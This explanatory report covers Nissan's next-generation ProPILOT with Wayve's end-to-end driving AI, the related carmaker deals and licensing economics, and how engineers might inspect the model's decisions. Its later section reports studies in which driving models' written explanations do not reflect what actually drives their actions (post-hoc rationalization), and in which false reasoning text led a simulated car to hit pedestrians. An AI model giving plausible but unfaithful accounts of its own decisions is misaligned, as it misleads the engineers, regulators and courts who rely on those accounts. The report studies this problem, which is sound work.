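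At 110 km/h, a car braking firmly, at 7 metres per second squared, needs about 67 metres to stop, even if it brakes immediately. With cameras alone, it would hit a stationary obstacle that first came into view at 50 metres, unless the car could steer around it. The lidar would give it more than twice the distance it needs to stop.

Accounts of the other sensors are less consistent. Mobility Outlook's *Nissan To Launch Next-Gen ProPILOT With Ground Truth Perception, AI-Driven Collision Avoidance* (2025) describes Ground Truth Perception as combining data from lidar, cameras and radar, and What Car? uses the name for the whole set of sensors. Iijima told Barretto that shadows can confuse a camera but not radar or lidar, which detect the physical object. But Auto Express reported that the prototype had radars for parking and for regulatory reasons, and that the system did not depend on them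 for driving.

It is also unclear whether Nissan's technology can overrule Wayve's. Suppose the lidar detects a tyre on a dark highway that the model has missed in the camera images. The lidar data might go into the Wayve model, which would then plan a path around the tyre. Alternatively, a separate Nissan program might compare the model's path with the lidar data and brake if the two conflict. Nissan did not specify in its September 2025 release which of these it uses. A separate check would fit Iijima's description of the lidar as insurance, and Nissan could build one into its control software, but neither point confirms that it has.

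A separate check could prevent a crash even if nobody understood why the model had made the mistake. But it could also brake for something harmless, such as a plastic bag, and cause the car behind to hit the Nissan. Engineers would have to decide how much certainty to require before the check overrules the model.

### The December 2025 agreements

On 10 December 2025, Nissan and Wayve announced that they had signed definitive agreements (Awan, 2025, *Nissan to integrate Wayve AI tech in next-gen ProPilot ADAS*). The agreements cover both conventional driver assistance and point-to-point driving, in which the car follows a route to a destination. In September Nissan had mentioned only "select production models" for Japan, but the December announcement covered a broad range of vehicles and markets, including Japan and North America. Jiji Press reported that the range would run from small cars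 to luxury models.

Kendall told AFP that Wayve would work with the vehicles Nissan has, leaving the choice of hardware to the carmaker. That flexibility is useful for Nissan's varied range, since the price of a small car may not cover the sensors used in a luxury one. Nissan Insider's *Nissan and Wayve sign agreements to deliver next-generation driver assistance technology* (2025), which closely follows the announcement, gives no price, number of cars or date for any model after the first.

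In the announcement's one sentence on learning from customers' cars, the companies said that putting the system into mass-produced vehicles would allow both of them "to learn from diverse real-world driving conditions", with the aim of continuous improvement and of making Nissan's driving technology more competitive in the long term. This suggests that Wayve will benefit from data that Nissan's customers generate, but it states a purpose rather than contractual rights. The companies did not explain whether video would leave the car, who would own it, whether car owners could refuse, or whether Wayve could use the data to train the model it supplies to other carmakers and robotaxi operators.

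Iijima told What Car? that production cars would also be able to learn their owner's driving style. A car could do this without sending anything to Wayve. The magazine expects the cars to have three settings, similar to today's eco, normal and sport modes.

### Valeo becomes the system supplier

In October 2026 Nissan selected the French parts maker Valeo as the "System Tier-1" supplier for the new ProPILOT. Valeo will integrate the Wayve AI Driver with its own hardware and software, according to *Valeo selected by Nissan as partner for ProPILOT* (Leggett, 2026). Wayve has its own agreements with Nissan, but its software will reach Nissan's customers as part of a larger system. The appointment also moves the programme from a handful of prototypes towards production.

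Valeo's involvement makes it harder to assign blame for a fault. If a car brakes too late, the cause might be a dirty camera, an overloaded computer, Wayve's model or the software that sends the command to the brakes. Under a typical Tier 1 contract, Valeo would be responsible to Nissan for the complete system and would have to find the cause. Wayve might then have to correct the model, and the companies' contracts would determine whether it also shared the cost with Valeo or Nissan. The car's owner would still turn to Nissan about a defect and be responsible for the driving.

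### The Elgrand first, then other models

The first car with the system will be the Elgrand, a large minivan that Nissan sells in Japan. Nissan's official target is fiscal 2027, which ends on 31 March 2028, according to CarSifu's *Nissan to launch next-gen ProPILOT with AI by 1Q28*. Journalists who went to Tokyo reported different dates. Auto Express, The Drive and What Car? gave 2027, while Edmunds reported a target of early 2028 for the Elgrand and gave mid-2028, after the official target, as the latest date for the system.

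Nissan launched the redesigned Elgrand in Japan in July 2026, its first overhaul in 16 years, in a market segment that Toyota dominates, according to Japan Today's *Nissan aims to regain momentum with launch of redesigned Elgrand minivan*. The new ProPILOT will therefore arrive at least eight months after the van went on sale.

The Elgrand is a hybrid in which the engine works as a generator and an electric motor drives the wheels. Iijima told What Car? that electric cars suit automated driving better than petrol or diesel ones because their power is instant and predictable, so the Elgrand's electric motor should help. Nissan still has to move the sensors from the prototype's roof box into the body of the van. When Iijima spoke to Auto Express, the company had not chosen the final set of sensors, though he ruled out using cameras alone.

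Nissan does not sell the Elgrand in the United States, as Carscoops' *Nissan's New Luxury Minivan Makes The Sienna Look Ancient* (2026) points out, so it needs another model for the system there. It had not chosen one when Iijima spoke to The Drive, but he said other markets would follow Japan "as soon as possible". What Car? expects the Ariya and the Leaf to get the system after the Elgrand. A Tokyo robotaxi pilot planned for late 2026 will also use a Leaf with Wayve's software, according to AutoTechInsight's *Uber Japan signs Hinomaru Kotsu for Tokyo robo-taxi pilot*.

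Nissan eventually wants to offer the system on 90% of its models worldwide, Edmunds reported. The number of cars using Wayve's software will depend largely on the system's price. Nissan had not set one when The Drive asked, but Iijima said it had to be "reasonable" because the company wants mass adoption.

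## 2026: carmakers invest, and Stellantis and Mercedes-Benz sign

On 25 February 2026, eleven weeks after it signed the contract with Nissan, Wayve announced its largest funding round so far. Nissan, Stellantis and Mercedes-Benz bought shares. Stellantis then signed a software agreement in May and Mercedes-Benz signed a production contract in September, so all three carmaker investors are now also customers.

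### The February round

Wayve raised $1.2 billion at a post-money valuation of $8.6 billion, which includes the new cash, or $7.4 billion without it. The investors together bought about 14% of the company. The venture capital firms Eclipse and Balderton led the round with SoftBank's Vision Fund 2. Microsoft, Nvidia and Uber also took part, and the new investors included the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan and the investment manager Baillie Gifford. The state-owned British Business Bank invested £25 million, which would buy roughly 0.4% of the company at that valuation. Wayve did not announce how much each carmaker invested.

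The headline figure of $1.5 billion includes capital that Uber will invest only as Wayve reaches agreed milestones, in addition to the shares Uber bought in the round. GuruFocus' *Wayve Raises $1.5 Billion at $8.6 Billion Valuation* puts this conditional capital at $300 million, which is the difference between the headline figure and the total for the round. Cooley (2026), the law firm that advised Uber, wrote that the money will support several years of robotaxi deployments on Uber's network. Neither Cooley nor Wayve described the milestones, but since the money is for robotaxis, they probably don't depend on consumer car sales.

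Press reports often combine the two sums. In *Mercedes-Benz signs deal to put Wayve AI Driver in cars*, Lambert (2026) refers to a "$1.5 billion Series D round", although the Series D raised $1.2 billion. Reuters's figure of $2.8 billion for Wayve's total fundraising also includes Uber's conditional money.

Kendall told Reuters that Wayve still had the "vast majority of the capital" from its 2024 round, and that the new money gave it the strength to maintain products in the market for decades. Long-term support matters more to carmakers than to most software customers, because a car sold in 2028 may still be on the road in the 2040s, and someone will have to fix any faults or security holes in its software.

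Kendall also said that Wayve still planned to float on the stock market in the long term. In July, employees began selling $85 million of their shares through the London Stock Exchange's Private Securities Market, which lets staff of unlisted companies sell some of their holdings. It was the first employee share sale on that market, according to *Wayve staff cash in $85m in UK's first private market share sale* (Young, 2026). The proceeds went to the employees, so the sale raised no money for Wayve.

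### Customers as shareholders

A small stake in Wayve is a fairly cheap hedge for a carmaker. The stake gains value from competitors' fees if Wayve's software becomes a standard that they also license, and if Wayve fails, the carmaker loses far less than it might have spent developing its own system. Reuters noted that General Motors, Ford and Stellantis had all abandoned very expensive efforts to build self-driving cars. Investors also usually receive regular financial information, which helps a carmaker judge whether its supplier will survive.

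None of the three carmakers controls Wayve. CompTrack's *WAYVE TECHNOLOGIES LTD*, a company-data page from June 2026, lists a SoftBank fund as the largest shareholder, with 35.0%, and Kendall with 8.2%. The carmakers share the round's 14% with its other investors. That should reassure a fourth carmaker that might want Wayve's software but worry about giving its product plans and driving data to a company its competitors partly own. It would still want to know whether the three have special rights, such as early access to new versions.

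The investments are weak evidence that the software works well. A carmaker that owns shares benefits when Wayve looks successful, so the praise from the chief executives of Nissan and Stellantis in the February announcement is not independent. The Mercedes-Benz production contract is better evidence. The two companies had done several years of technical work together before the deal, according to Business Quarter's *Wayve secures Mercedes autonomous driving production deal* (2026), and Mercedes-Benz had other suppliers to choose from.

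Some of the other investors also do business with Wayve. Lambert reported that the company trained the system for Mercedes-Benz on Nvidia equipment in Microsoft's Azure data centres. Part of the money Wayve raised therefore goes back to both shareholders as payment for computing. Nvidia also sells driving software that competes with Wayve's, and it stands to make money whichever of the two a carmaker picks.

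### Stellantis buys a supervised system

Stellantis and Wayve announced their partnership on 21 May 2026, according to WardsAuto. The first product is a hands-free, door-to-door system for highways and city streets, which Stellantis classes as Level 2++. Stellantis plans to launch the first vehicle with it in North America in 2028 and expects to add other vehicle platforms and markets later. It has not named the model or said how many cars will get the system.

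Wayve's software will go into STLA AutoDrive, one of three technology platforms that Stellantis is building into its new cars. The other two are STLA Brain, for computing, and STLA SmartCockpit, for the screens and controls. Stellantis launched AutoDrive in February 2025 as its first automated-driving system developed in-house, and its main feature then was Level 3 driving. According to S&P Global (2025), the car could steer, brake and keep its distance in stop-and-go traffic at up to 60 km/h while the driver did something else. The system would work at night and in difficult weather, and would clean its own sensors. At higher speeds it would offer only driver assistance, such as adaptive cruise control and lane centring, though Stellantis hoped to raise the limit to 95 km/h later.

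No Stellantis customer received the Level 3 function in the months that followed. In August 2025 news reports, citing people who knew about the programme, said Stellantis had shelved it because of high costs, technical difficulties and doubts about customer demand. Stellantis replied that it had the technology ready but had not launched it because demand was limited. Nine months later the company announced it would put Wayve's supervised system into the same platform.

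The two products offer very different benefits. On a 50-minute commute with ten minutes in a motorway jam, the Level 3 system would have let the driver read messages during the jam, but they would have had to drive the other 40 minutes with ordinary assistance. The Wayve system is meant to steer, brake and navigate for the whole trip, but the driver has to watch the road throughout. Someone who wants their time back might prefer the Level 3 system, while someone who finds city driving tiring would probably get more from Wayve's.

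The Level 3 system is harder to build, even though it works in fewer places, because it can't rely on a driver watching the road. Cost also contributed to other carmakers' retreat from Level 3. CleanTechnica reported in February that BMW had indicated cost was a major reason for fitting the 7 Series with the simpler assistance package from the iX3.

Stellantis also says the partnership has "a pathway to support higher levels of automation", but the May agreement includes no date or vehicle for anything above Level 2++. Stellantis has since signed a separate memorandum with Wayve and Uber about robotaxis.

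### Hands-free driving in the United States and under UN rules

The product that Stellantis describes fits American rules more easily than European ones. Carmakers in the United States certify their own vehicles, and no federal safety standard deals specifically with hands-free driver assistance. A company can therefore sell a car with hands-free city driving without first showing a regulator that the function is safe. Once such cars are on the road, the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, requires companies to report certain crashes involving Level 2 systems. State traffic laws apply to the person supervising the car.

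UN Regulation 171 is stricter. Even after the June 2026 amendments, the driver has to hold the wheel except on motorways. A Stellantis car built to those rules could still follow a route from door to door, but it would prompt the driver to hold the wheel at the end of the slip road. Germany approved a Mercedes-Benz point-to-point system in November, which suggests that assistance in cities is not itself the obstacle in Europe.

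Despite the restriction, EU law lets a national authority provisionally approve a new technology that doesn't fit the existing rules if the carmaker shows that it is at least as safe. The approval is valid only in that authority's country until the European Commission decides on it, although other member states may accept it earlier. This might suit a carmaker that wants to start in one country, but it is less attractive to a company with brands across the continent, which would have to plan a launch around decisions it can't predict.

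The difference in rules is a good reason to begin in North America, but Stellantis has not said this was its reason. Nissan is starting in Japan, which takes part in the UN agreement on vehicle rules, so a carmaker can evidently plan a launch around UN approval. North America is also the home market of Jeep and Ram, whose large vehicles can absorb the price of extra sensors more easily than a small Fiat can. Stellantis also has to catch up there with Tesla, General Motors and Ford, which already sell systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel on at least some roads. North America would probably have been an obvious first choice even if the rules were identical.

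American rules also carry risks, because Stellantis may sell thousands of cars before learning that the regulator considers the system unsafe. A software update can correct many faults quickly, but if the regulator decided that the driver-monitoring camera was inadequate, Stellantis might have to replace hardware or restrict the function.

### Mercedes-Benz adds a third supplier

On 22 September 2026 Mercedes-Benz and Wayve announced a definitive production agreement for "advanced urban and highway point-to-point driving assistance". The software will run with MB.OS, Mercedes-Benz's operating system. Jörg Burzer, the carmaker's chief technology officer, called it the first use of the Wayve AI Driver in the premium segment and said the two companies wanted to offer it worldwide.

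Lambert pointed out that the companies did not name an SAE level or any models, and gave no date more precise than "within the next two years". Musa added that they had not named the first markets either. The word "assistance" suggests a Level 2 system, because a Level 3 system would normally be described as automated driving. Lambert wrote that integration would start within two years, but Business Quarter reported that the first customer applications would start in that time. If Business Quarter is right, a Mercedes-Benz customer should have the software by September 2028, around the time Stellantis plans its first car with it.

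Lambert counted three driving systems at Mercedes-Benz, which works with Nvidia and Momenta, a Chinese developer of driving software, as well as Wayve. The contract does not make Wayve the carmaker's main supplier.

Nvidia already supplies the assistance software in the CLA, a smaller Mercedes-Benz. Mercedes-Benz has also announced a robotaxi project with Nvidia and Uber based on the new S-Class, for which Nvidia supplies the computing and sensor design and the Level 4 software. Anderson (2026) reported in *Mercedes Is Marching Towards Level 4 Autonomy Thanks To Nvidia* that the carmaker adopted Nvidia's Drive AGX in-car computer in October 2026, a month after the Wayve contract, to help it reach Level 4. Momenta is working on another S-Class robotaxi, with the mobility company Lumo as the operator.

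Mercedes-Benz has chosen Wayve for private cars but given its announced S-Class robotaxi projects to two of Wayve's competitors. Kendall told Reuters in February that Wayve was working with Mercedes-Benz on "consumer and robotaxi applications", so the two companies may still develop a robotaxi together. But the September agreement covers only driver assistance. Mercedes-Benz has not yet made the move Wayve predicts for carmakers, from supervised cars to driverless ones with the same software.

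### Why a carmaker keeps several suppliers

Geography is one reason. Traffic differs between Shanghai and Stuttgart, and China restricts the export of mapping and driving data, which favours a supplier that trains its software there. The United States is barring software with close links to China from cars with Level 3 or higher automation, starting with model year 2027. A global carmaker would struggle to find one supplier that both governments fully accept.

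A second supplier also protects the carmaker if the first is late, raises its prices or goes out of business. A carmaker with two working systems can compare them on the same roads and use the result in negotiations. It can also fit a more expensive system to an S-Class than to a small car. CBT News' *Nvidia, Mercedes-Benz advance robotaxi plans with Uber* calls this a "multi-track approach".

In an interview by Dickmann (2026) for the trade service DVN, Mercedes-Benz's head of driver assistance explained why the company buys models from outside. He divided the robotaxi business into three parts: a vehicle platform, the software models and the fleet operators. He said carmakers are good at the platform, where high volumes bring down the cost, while investors are investing heavily in companies such as Momenta and Nvidia to develop the models. He did not expect one company to take the whole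 market.

Using three systems is expensive, though. Engineers have to connect each one to the car's brakes, steering and displays, test it, get it approved, and repeat much of this for updates. Data from one system may also be of little use for improving another. MB.OS should reduce the work because, as a common operating system, it gives each supplier the same connections to the car. It should also make it easier for Mercedes-Benz to replace a supplier, which leaves Wayve with less security than a production contract might suggest.

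### How a licence earns money

A software supplier to the car industry can earn money at several stages. The carmaker may pay it to fit the software to a new model before any cars are sold. Once production starts, the carmaker typically pays a fee for each car that has the software. If owners subscribe to the function, the supplier may receive part of that income for as long as they keep paying. Tesla charged American owners $99 a month for its supervised system in early 2026, so a popular subscription can bring in a lot over the life of a car.

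Wayve has not published its fee per car or said which of these payments its contracts include. Kendall said in *Self-driving tech startup Wayve raises $1.2B from Nvidia, Uber, and three automakers* that licensing has a larger potential market than running robotaxis or building cars, but works only for software that isn't tied to one set of sensors, one type of computer or a detailed map. A supplier without that flexibility would have to rebuild much of its product for every customer, and its fee would have to cover that work.

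Wayve's pre-tax loss rose from £23.5 million to £41.1 million in the year to August 2023, according to City AM's *Wayve*. Tech.eu's *Wayve sees leap in headcount to 650, amid expansion into new markets* (2025) reported that the loss reached £62 million in the year to August 2024, when Wayve had no material revenue. Those accounts predate all three carmaker agreements. Wayve has since changed its financial year-end, and its next accounts, covering the period to December 2025, were due by 30 September 2026.

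Endole's *Wayve Technologies Ltd*, another company-data page, lists £887 million in cash, enough to cover the 2024 loss about 14 times. But Wayve's costs have probably risen substantially since then, as its staff grew from 263 in August 2024 to about 650 by July 2025. If the loss grew in proportion to staff numbers, it would now be about £153 million a year. This is a rough estimate, since the cost of training models doesn't depend directly on headcount.

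The following example is illustrative, because the fee is invented. Suppose a carmaker pays Wayve £250 for each car, and Wayve spends £50 per car on updates and support. That leaves £200. The number of cars Wayve needs each year is the annual loss divided by what it keeps from each car:

£62 million ÷ £200 = 310,000 cars a year

At the estimated loss of £153 million, the same calculation gives about 770,000 cars. The result depends heavily on the fee.

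| Wayve keeps per car (assumed) | Cars a year to cover a £62 million loss | Cars a year to cover a £153 million loss |
|---|---|---|
| £50 | 1,240,000 | 3,060,000 |
| £200 | 310,000 | 770,000 |
| £500 | 124,000 | 306,000 |

Nissan, Stellantis and Mercedes-Benz together sell roughly ten million vehicles a year. Under the assumptions in the table's middle row, Wayve would need its software in about 3% of those vehicles to cover the smaller loss and 8% to cover the larger one. Those shares are plausible if the system becomes a common option, but not if each carmaker restricts it to one or two expensive models. Nissan's aim of offering it on 90% of its models matters more to Wayve's income than the prestige of the Mercedes-Benz contract. But if Wayve earns its fee only when a customer chooses the option, it may earn nothing from most of the cars that could have the software.

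Wayve's costs also come well before its income. According to Sequoia Capital's summary of its interview with Kendall, Wayve had to adopt the reliability and quality standards of companies that build millions of vehicles. It has to do that work before the first Elgrand with its software is sold, and sales will then take years to grow as carmakers add more models. The February funding round makes that wait much less risky.

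### The rival offers

Carmakers that don't want to develop their own software can choose among several suppliers, whose offerings differ mainly in how much hardware comes with the software.

| Company | What a carmaker can buy | Ties to particular hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Wayve | Driving software and tools for adapting it | Designed for many sensors and chips |
| Nvidia | In-car computer, sensor design, driving software and simulation | Runs on Nvidia's computer |
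| Mobileye | Its own chip with driving software, and maps | Runs on Mobileye's chip |
| Momenta | Driving software, already in production cars in China | Works with several chips |
| Tesla | Nothing so far, although it has offered to license its software | Developed for Tesla's cameras and computer |

Nvidia's offer overlaps most with Wayve's. Nvidia says its DRIVE AV software supports both Level 2 point-to-point driving and Level 4-ready cars, much as Wayve promises one model for supervised and driverless cars. Nvidia can also sell the carmaker the computer, and it supplies open models, called Alpamayo, that are meant to reason through difficult situations step by step. Because it earns money from the chips, it can charge less for the software than a company that sells only software. A carmaker that accepts the whole package has less to integrate but depends more on one company.

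Wayve's main selling point against Nvidia is that customers can choose their own hardware. Kendall said this meant Wayve could license its software to practically any developer of driverless cars, Shirouzu reported. A carmaker could also change chip suppliers without starting again. But Wayve has to adapt and test its software for each combination of hardware, and a supplier that designs its own chip can tune its software to that chip more closely.

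Mobileye, an Israeli company that Intel controls, has a much longer record with carmakers than Wayve. For years it has supplied the chips and software behind lane-keeping and automatic braking in ordinary cars, and its SuperVision system adds supervised hands-free driving. It also builds maps from data that its customers' cars collect, so it doesn't have to send out special mapping vehicles. The maps can show lanes that a car's cameras can't yet see. Wayve doesn't have to keep such maps up to date, but its model has to interpret more of each junction when the car arrives. A cautious carmaker might prefer Mobileye for its record, while one that wants control over how its cars drive may find a ready-made package too restrictive.

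Momenta's business is the most like Wayve's. It licenses software to carmakers and also develops robotaxis, using data from customers' cars to improve both. Because customers already drive cars with its software, Momenta can show carmakers how the software behaves in daily use and collect examples of rare situations. Wayve cannot do this on a similar scale until Nissan starts deliveries. In the United States, however, restrictions on Chinese software give Wayve an advantage for any car above Level 2.

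Tesla has the most experience with supervised city driving in private American cars. Elon Musk has said that Tesla is willing to license its software, but by the end of 2025 it had not announced any carmaker as a customer. A licensee would be paying a direct competitor and might have to copy much of Tesla's camera and computer design. Many carmakers will want to avoid both, which is partly why Wayve has a market.

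Outsiders can't easily tell which of these systems drives best. For Heise's *On the road in the Mercedes CLA with Level 2++*, a reporter rode for 45 minutes in a CLA with Nvidia's software and found that it reliably handled red lights, stop signs and people stepping into the road. Three situations did not go perfectly, though none became dangerous. In one, the car drove a little too close to oncoming traffic while other vehicles were passing an obstruction. The Tokyo rides in Nissan's Wayve-driven Ariya aren't a fair comparison because they followed a rehearsed route in another country. A carmaker can test competing systems on the same roads for months, so its engineers know far more about which is better than anyone can learn from these rides. Mercedes-Benz can make that comparison and has decided to keep all three suppliers.

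## July 2026: Nissan wants to see how the software decides

Less than seven months after Nissan signed its contract with Wayve, Nissan's technology chief, Eiichi Akashi, called Wayve's system the "most advanced" but said it is "difficult to peer into it and see how it makes decisions". Norihiko Shirouzu reported his remarks in a Reuters article that Claims Journal carried on 1 July 2026. Akashi's team was assessing the system closely before its launch in the Elgrand minivan, and Shirouzu wrote that Nissan was still trying to get comfortable with Wayve's approach to safety.

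The launch was then nine to 21 months away, and a carmaker would normally still be doing safety work at that stage. Akashi did not report a fault or suggest a dispute with Wayve or a plan to withdraw. His remarks are also consistent with Nissan's praise in September 2025, when it compared the prototype's decisions to those of "an experienced and attentive human", because a car can drive like that on every test route while its engineers remain unsure why.

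Nissan has since continued with the programme. Leggett reported that it appointed Valeo as the system supplier in October, which would be unlikely if Nissan were preparing to drop the software. The appointment doesn't show whether Akashi's team is now satisfied.

### What there is to see

Wayve's president, Erez Dagan, told Auto Express that the company's model doesn't first build a full description of the car's surroundings, as other systems do. Engineers may therefore have no such description to read after an incident. Between the camera images and the planned path, the model produces only long lists of numbers. Engineers can inspect every number, but no single one stands for "this pedestrian will probably wait", so full access to Wayve's model would not solve Akashi's problem.

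In an imaginary near-miss, a supervised Elgrand approaches a junction at 40 km/h. The light is green, a pedestrian is standing at the crossing and a van is parked nearby. The car keeps its speed. When it is 13 metres away, the pedestrian steps into the road, and the car brakes hard and stops less than a metre short.

Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, use a similar scene to separate what a driver can see from what should affect the driving. They call the green light "active" because it is the reason the car is proceeding. The pedestrian is "dormant", with no effect yet, but would have a large one after a single step. The parked vehicle is a "distractor", with no plausible effect.

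Nissan's engineers might first want an explanation of this one decision, because each possible cause needs a different repair. The model may have missed the pedestrian, treated them as irrelevant, or detected them and expected them to wait. Or it may have planned to slow down, but another part of the car lost the command.

They would also want to predict what the car will do in new scenes, such as when a child is at the crossing or when it's raining at dusk. Knowing the cause of one near-miss helps, but it doesn't show how often the same thing will happen elsewhere. Even without an explanation, engineers can sometimes predict the car's behavior well by testing it in many similar scenes and counting the failures.

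Engineers can't confirm that a fault is fixed just by replaying the recording, because the retrained model may slow down only for that pedestrian at that crossing. They also need to test it on variations that they did not use in training. If the model passes *n* independent tests without a failure, they can be 95% confident that its failure rate in such scenes is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 tests, and showing that it is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000. The engineers also have to rerun their older tests, because retraining can make the car worse at something else.

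Regulators and courts need another kind of evidence. If the car had hit the pedestrian, a court might want the sensor recordings, the software version, the brake commands and the driver-monitoring camera's record of where the driver was looking. It might also ask whether Nissan knew of similar cases. A regulator would care more about how Nissan decided the remaining risk was acceptable. Neither could rely on the software's explanation of its decision without some proof that the explanation was accurate.

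### Wayve's safety map

Shirouzu reported that Wayve's driving engine produces a "safety map" of traffic as it develops and identifies safe paths for the car. This should make a near-miss easier to explain. If a car kept its speed as it approached a pedestrian, the map would show whether the model had wrongly marked the road in front of the pedestrian as safe, or had marked it as risky and then chosen the wrong path.

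The map's usefulness depends on how it affects the driving, which the article does not describe. Wayve may let the car choose only from paths that the map shows as safe, which would make the map part of the decision. But a network can also produce a map and a path as separate outputs, which may disagree. Nissan could test this by altering the map inside the software, for example by marking a clear stretch of road as blocked. If the car still drove through it, that would suggest the map does little to keep the car on safe paths.

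Even if the map controls the path, when the same model produces both, a pedestrian it fails to detect will be missing from the map and the path won't account for them. The map can help engineers find such an error afterwards, but it can't prevent it.

### Explanations in words

Wayve has also tried to make its driving models explain their driving in words. In September 2023 it launched LINGO-1, a model that answers questions about the driving and gives reasons for it. Kendall told Fortune (2023) that language was "such a powerful way" to make a driving AI safe, understandable and relatable. LINGO-2 followed in 2024 and produced a commentary and a driving path. In his 2025 slides, Fabris still listed LINGO as Wayve's "language model for explainability".

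After the near-miss, such a model might generate the explanation that it braked because a pedestrian stepped into the road. That would be true, but it would not explain why the car had kept its speed until then. Such an explanation could also be plausible but false. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of reasoning in driving models, calls this risk "post-hoc rationalization", where the text justifies an action that something else caused.

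Several groups have tested for this in models that write out their reasoning before producing a path. None tested a Wayve model, so their results show how the method can fail but not how often LINGO fails in those ways.

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, built a set of about 50,000 driving examples and trained the same models with different information missing. Removing the written reasoning barely changed the quality of the planned paths, while removing the car's speed, recent movement and route made them much worse. One version received only this background information as text, with no camera images or reasoning, and planned as well as the full model or better. It was apparently continuing the car's recent motion, much like the copycat problem in imitation learning.

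These results show that a model can learn to plan without its reasoning, but not whether a finished model uses the reasoning it has written. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *VLADriveBench* by replacing the reasoning text inside three finished models as they drove in a simulator, while keeping everything else the same. The team works at Uber, which owns shares in Wayve. Putting a model's own text back in did not change its path at all, so the act of replacing the text had no effect of its own.

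One of the models was ORION, an open research model. The researchers took reasoning from a moment when ORION had braked and inserted it at every step of a drive along an empty road. The predicted path usually got shorter, as it should if the model was acting on the words. They then scrambled the words, and finally replaced them with one word from the original text, "depicts", repeated.

| Text inserted into ORION | Steps at which the path got shorter | Average change over 3 seconds |
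|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from a moment when it braked | 81.9% | −0.44 m |
| The same words in random order | 81.4% | −0.43 m |
| "depicts", repeated | 90.4% | −0.85 m |

ORION reacted to the text, but not to its meaning. Yet its stated intentions generally matched its driving better than those of the other two models did. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the words and the path were separate responses to the same images. A carmaker that checked only whether a model's explanations matched its behaviour would have found ORION's the most convincing.

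Nvidia's Alpamayo 1.5 did respond to the meaning of its reasoning. When the researchers inserted text about a car ahead on an empty road, the car travelled 20 metres less in six seconds than it would have otherwise. But this also means that mistakes in the reasoning can affect the driving. When a pedestrian was near the kerb and the inserted text said the road was clear, the simulated car hit the pedestrian in all four trials. When the pedestrian was in the middle of the lane, it hit them in three of four. Even with the false text, it always stopped for a car blocking the lane. Without the false text, it stopped every time in all three situations. The simulator's images differ from the real footage Nvidia used for training, which probably made the model rely more on text than it would on a real road.

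In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) later tested four models on real driving footage. They edited the models' reasoning, for instance by changing a planned move to the left into one to the right, and measured how far the path moved. They subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase to isolate the effect of meaning, then compared the result with the effect of blanking out the cameras. In Alpamayo 1.5, changing the meaning had 14% to 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras. In ORION and another research model, AutoVLA, it had about 3%, while deleting the text or replacing it with filler had about 16%.

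The team also checked whether the unedited models drove in the direction their text described. AutoVLA did so in 187 of 202 scenes from one dataset. Alpamayo 1.5 did so in only 71 of 155, slightly worse than chance. This measure may be too harsh because it uses only the side the path ends on, and a car that moves left within its lane on a right-hand bend can still end up on the right. Even so, AutoVLA's text described its direction well, though editing that text mostly had little effect on its driving. Edits had more effect on Alpamayo 1.5, even though its text described its direction badly.

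Chembu and colleagues tested whether models that understand a scene better also drive better in it. They asked 13 models what would happen if, for example, the light had been red, and compared ten driving models' paths with reference paths for the changed scenes. The best model answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, where guessing would get roughly 46%, and four models did worse than chance. Models that answered better did not produce better paths. The reference paths are less reliable than the questions, though, because they had to be computer-generated, as nobody can record what a driver would have done under a different light.

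Nissan could still use written explanations to search thousands of recordings for cases worth a closer look. Presenting them to a court as the reason for a crash would be risky unless Wayve had run experiments like these on the exact model in the car. The exact model matters because written reasoning takes time to produce, and developers often train a smaller, faster model to copy a large one. Nikkei Business' *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026), a report on a Japanese industry event, describes how Nvidia compresses its newest Alpamayo model from 34 billion parameters to about two billion for use in cars. The small model may drive nearly as well but lose the link between its written reasons and its actions.

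### Simulated testing

Simulation can help Wayve predict and fix the software's behavior, though it doesn't explain a decision. Wayve can use its GAIA world models to recreate the near-miss with a child instead of an adult, or with the van closer to the crossing, and run each version of the driving software through the same set of scenes. If the old model fails to slow down in 40 of 1,000 variations and the new one slows down in all of them, Nissan has good evidence of an improvement, even if nobody can identify the parameters responsible.

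The evidence is only as reliable as the scenes used to produce it. When Manalu and colleagues edited objects out of real footage, they rejected edits in which a car had disappeared but the red glow of its tail lights remained, because a model could still react to the glow. Generated scenes can contain similar clues that people overlook. A simulated pedestrian may also be more predictable than a real one.

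Wayve and the University of Warwick have worked on a way to judge whether a set of test scenes is good enough. The University of Warwick's *Driving AI with the first quantifiable safety framework* (2025) describes three steps. Developers check whether the data cover the conditions the car is likely to meet, check whether those conditions appear about as often as in reality, and justify any gaps. For example, a car that isn't designed for snow but will drive in London still needs some snowy scenes, because it occasionally snows there.

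The first two steps can conflict. If pedestrians step out in front of a car once in 100,000 crossings, a test set that matches reality needs 100,000 crossings to include one such case. Developers therefore have to include far more dangerous scenes than the car would normally encounter, and correct for this when they estimate how often it will fail on the road.

### A separate checker

Another option is to leave the model opaque and have a separate program check each path it produces before the car follows it. The program makes its own estimate of what is on the road, preferably from a different sensor such as lidar, and applies written rules. It might reject a path that crosses an occupied space, runs a red light or leaves too little room to stop. The car then follows a safer path or brakes. Engineers can read the rules and test them one at a time, and after an incident they can see which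 one applied.

A simple rule about stopping might require a clear distance of at least

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/2*a*

where *v* is the car's speed, *t* the delay before it brakes and *a* its deceleration. At 40 km/h, with a delay of 0.3 seconds and braking at 7 metres per second squared, *d* is about 12 metres. The pedestrian in the near-miss stepped out 13 metres ahead, so the car could just stop. At 10 metres, it would have hit them at about 20 km/h, even with a checker that reacted perfectly. A careful driver would have slowed to 30 km/h on seeing someone at the crossing, and could then have stopped in less than 8 metres.

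A checker that considers only what is already in the car's path would therefore miss the real mistake, which was not slowing down earlier. Engineers could add a rule to slow for anyone standing near a crossing, but in central Tokyo the car would then crawl past people waiting for a friend or looking at their phones. The engineers could add exceptions for people facing away from the road, but they would soon need exceptions to those exceptions.

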